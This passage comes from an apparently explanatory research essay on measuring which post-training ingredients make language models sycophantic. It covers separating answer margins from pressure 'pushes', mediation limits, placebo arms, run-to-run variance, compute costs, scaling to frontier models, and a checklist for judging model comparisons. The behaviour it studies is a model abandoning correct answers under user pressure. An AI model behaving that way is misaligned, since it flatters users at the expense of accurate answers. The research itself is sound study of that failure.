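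Variation between runs can be asymmetrical. Two of the three Greek models scored about 76% and the other 69%, so a recipe may occasionally fail. The analysis should keep such runs and use a permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the recipe labels to measure how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the observed one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found only one accuracy effect distinguishable from noise, a 6.9-point difference between training schedules, which they estimated across 15 separately trained models.

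### Testing whether an ingredient acts through margin or push

An ingredient can change the flip rate by changing the margin, the push or both. On a two-option test, the experimenter can separate these effects by calculating how many answers would flip if one model's margins were combined with another's pushes.

Suppose a placebo model answers five questions with margins of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and pressure lowers each margin by 2.5, which flips the first two answers. The ingredient adds 1 to every margin but also increases the effect of pressure from 2.5 to 3.5.

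| Margins from | Pushes from | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Placebo | 40% |
| Ingredient | Placebo | 20% |
| Placebo | Ingredient | 60% |
| Ingredient | Ingredient | 40% |

The ingredient made the model both firmer and more responsive to pressure, but the flip rate didn't change, so someone who measured only flips would conclude that the ingredient had no effect.

However, this calculation doesn't prove that raising the margins alone would have cut the flip rate to 20%, because the experimenter randomized the ingredient, not the margins. Training that raises margins might also make a model follow instructions more closely, which could increase the push. The calculation assumes that a question's push would stay the same if its margin changed, and no trained model in the experiment has the margins of one arm and the pushes of the other. This kind of analysis, called mediation, needs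 such assumptions even when the main experiment is perfectly randomized.

A stronger test directly changes a step in the suspected causal path. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a value, and the models became worse at arguing for the other side on request. They usually also failed to recognise which answer expressed that other side. Training them only to recognise it restored much of the lost ability and left their default views mostly unchanged, which is good evidence that recognition was part of the causal path.

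A group could train one set of models to answer plain questions more firmly, without any user pressure, and another to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant claim. If the first treatment raises margins without changing pushes and reproduces the ingredient's effect on flips, the ingredient plausibly affects flips through the margin. The group would have to measure both margins and pushes after training, since either treatment could change both.

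### What the possible results would mean

| Result | Most reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The student becomes more sycophantic when the more sycophantic of two equally capable teachers writes the better answers | Sycophancy passes from teacher to student, so developers should test their teachers for it |
| Only the teachers' difference in capability matters | Choosing firmer teachers will not solve the problem |
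| The placebo changes the flip rate as much as the ingredient does | Further training or the answer format is responsible |
| DPO has an effect and SFT does not, even with twice the passes | The contrast between better and worse answers matters |
| Disagreement examples lower both flips and valid corrections | The model has learned stubbornness |
| An ingredient has opposite effects on the two base models | No general claim about the ingredient is justified |
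| The effect disappears after reinforcement learning | The ingredient matters for the checkpoint but not for the final assistant |
| There is no clear difference and the confidence interval is wide | The experiment has not answered the question |

Showing that an ingredient has almost no effect can take more runs than finding a moderate one. If runs vary by 4 points and the true effect is zero, the group needs about 11 runs per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 5 points in either direction, and about 70 per arm to show that it is smaller than 2. The group should decide in advance which of these limits is small enough to ignore.

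### Cost

A DPO run on 100,000 pairs with a 7-billion-parameter model should take about 8 hours on one modern data-centre GPU, assuming 1,000 tokens for each answer and its prompt combined and 400 trillion operations a second. The 136 runs without reinforcement learning would need at most about 1,100 GPU-hours, or perhaps 3,000 with longer texts, failures and testing. LoRA, which trains small add-on weights instead of the whole model, would need even less compute. Liu and colleagues found the same general pattern with LoRA as with full training, but a weaker effect on average, so LoRA is better for pilots than for the main comparison.

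Reinforcement learning is much more expensive because the model generates many answers during training. Kang and colleagues used more than a million GPU-hours to train and test hundreds of models, or thousands per model. The 20 runs on stage order could therefore cost more than everything else, and a group with little money should do them last.

### From 7 billion parameters to frontier models

Blank and colleagues trained only students with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may not respond the same way. Even the same change in push could flip a different share of answers. If an ingredient increases every push from 3 to 4, it flips only the answers with margins between 3 and 4, and a frontier model may have few of those. Predictions for larger models should therefore start from margins and pushes rather than flip rates.

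Comparisons of larger models show that post-training can greatly affect sycophancy. According to Pandey, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B share the same base weights and differ only in their post-training, yet sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%. But Meta changed the whole post-training recipe, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible. Sycophancy was 3.6 times as high in Zephyr 7B as in the Mistral model it came from, so further post-training doesn't always help.

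A practical test of transfer is to repeat the most important comparison at several sizes of one model family, say 1, 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The group would publish a prediction for the largest size before training it. A correct prediction would make extrapolation to a frontier model more credible than results from a single size would, but it wouldn't prove anything about that model, which may have had far more reinforcement learning and may reason before answering.

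Developers could answer the question for their own models. They already have the starting checkpoints and the data, and they could release useful results without releasing weights:

- Flip rates on one fixed test for the base model and after every training stage, with the number of questions.
- A comparison of the final stage with and without one ingredient. For GPT-5, this could be the reward signal against sycophancy.
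- The variation between at least a few repeated runs of a cheap stage, even at a smaller size.
- The names of the models that wrote or judged the training answers, and their own flip rates.
- Margins and pushes, or how often the model gave each answer over repeated attempts, where token probabilities are unavailable.

The comparison with and without one ingredient is the most valuable, because no amount of testing from outside can replace it.

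### A checklist for judging a comparison between models

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the comparison describes the finished models but provides little evidence about the effects of their training.

1. Does the claim name a specific ingredient of training, and did somebody vary it on purpose?
2. Did the compared models start from the same base model or checkpoint?
3. If they didn't, did the researchers account for differences in capability before post-training?
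4. Does the score separate answers the model abandoned from answers it already had wrong?
5. Does the test also reward a justified change of mind?
6. Did all the models have the same system prompt, a suitable chat format and comparable reasoning settings?
7. How many separately trained models or families support the claim, and does the margin of error cover them or only the questions?
8. Was there a placebo with the same amount of training?
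9. Did the researchers choose the outcome before seeing the results?
10. Does the result hold on another kind of sycophancy, or does the claim mention only the kind they tested?
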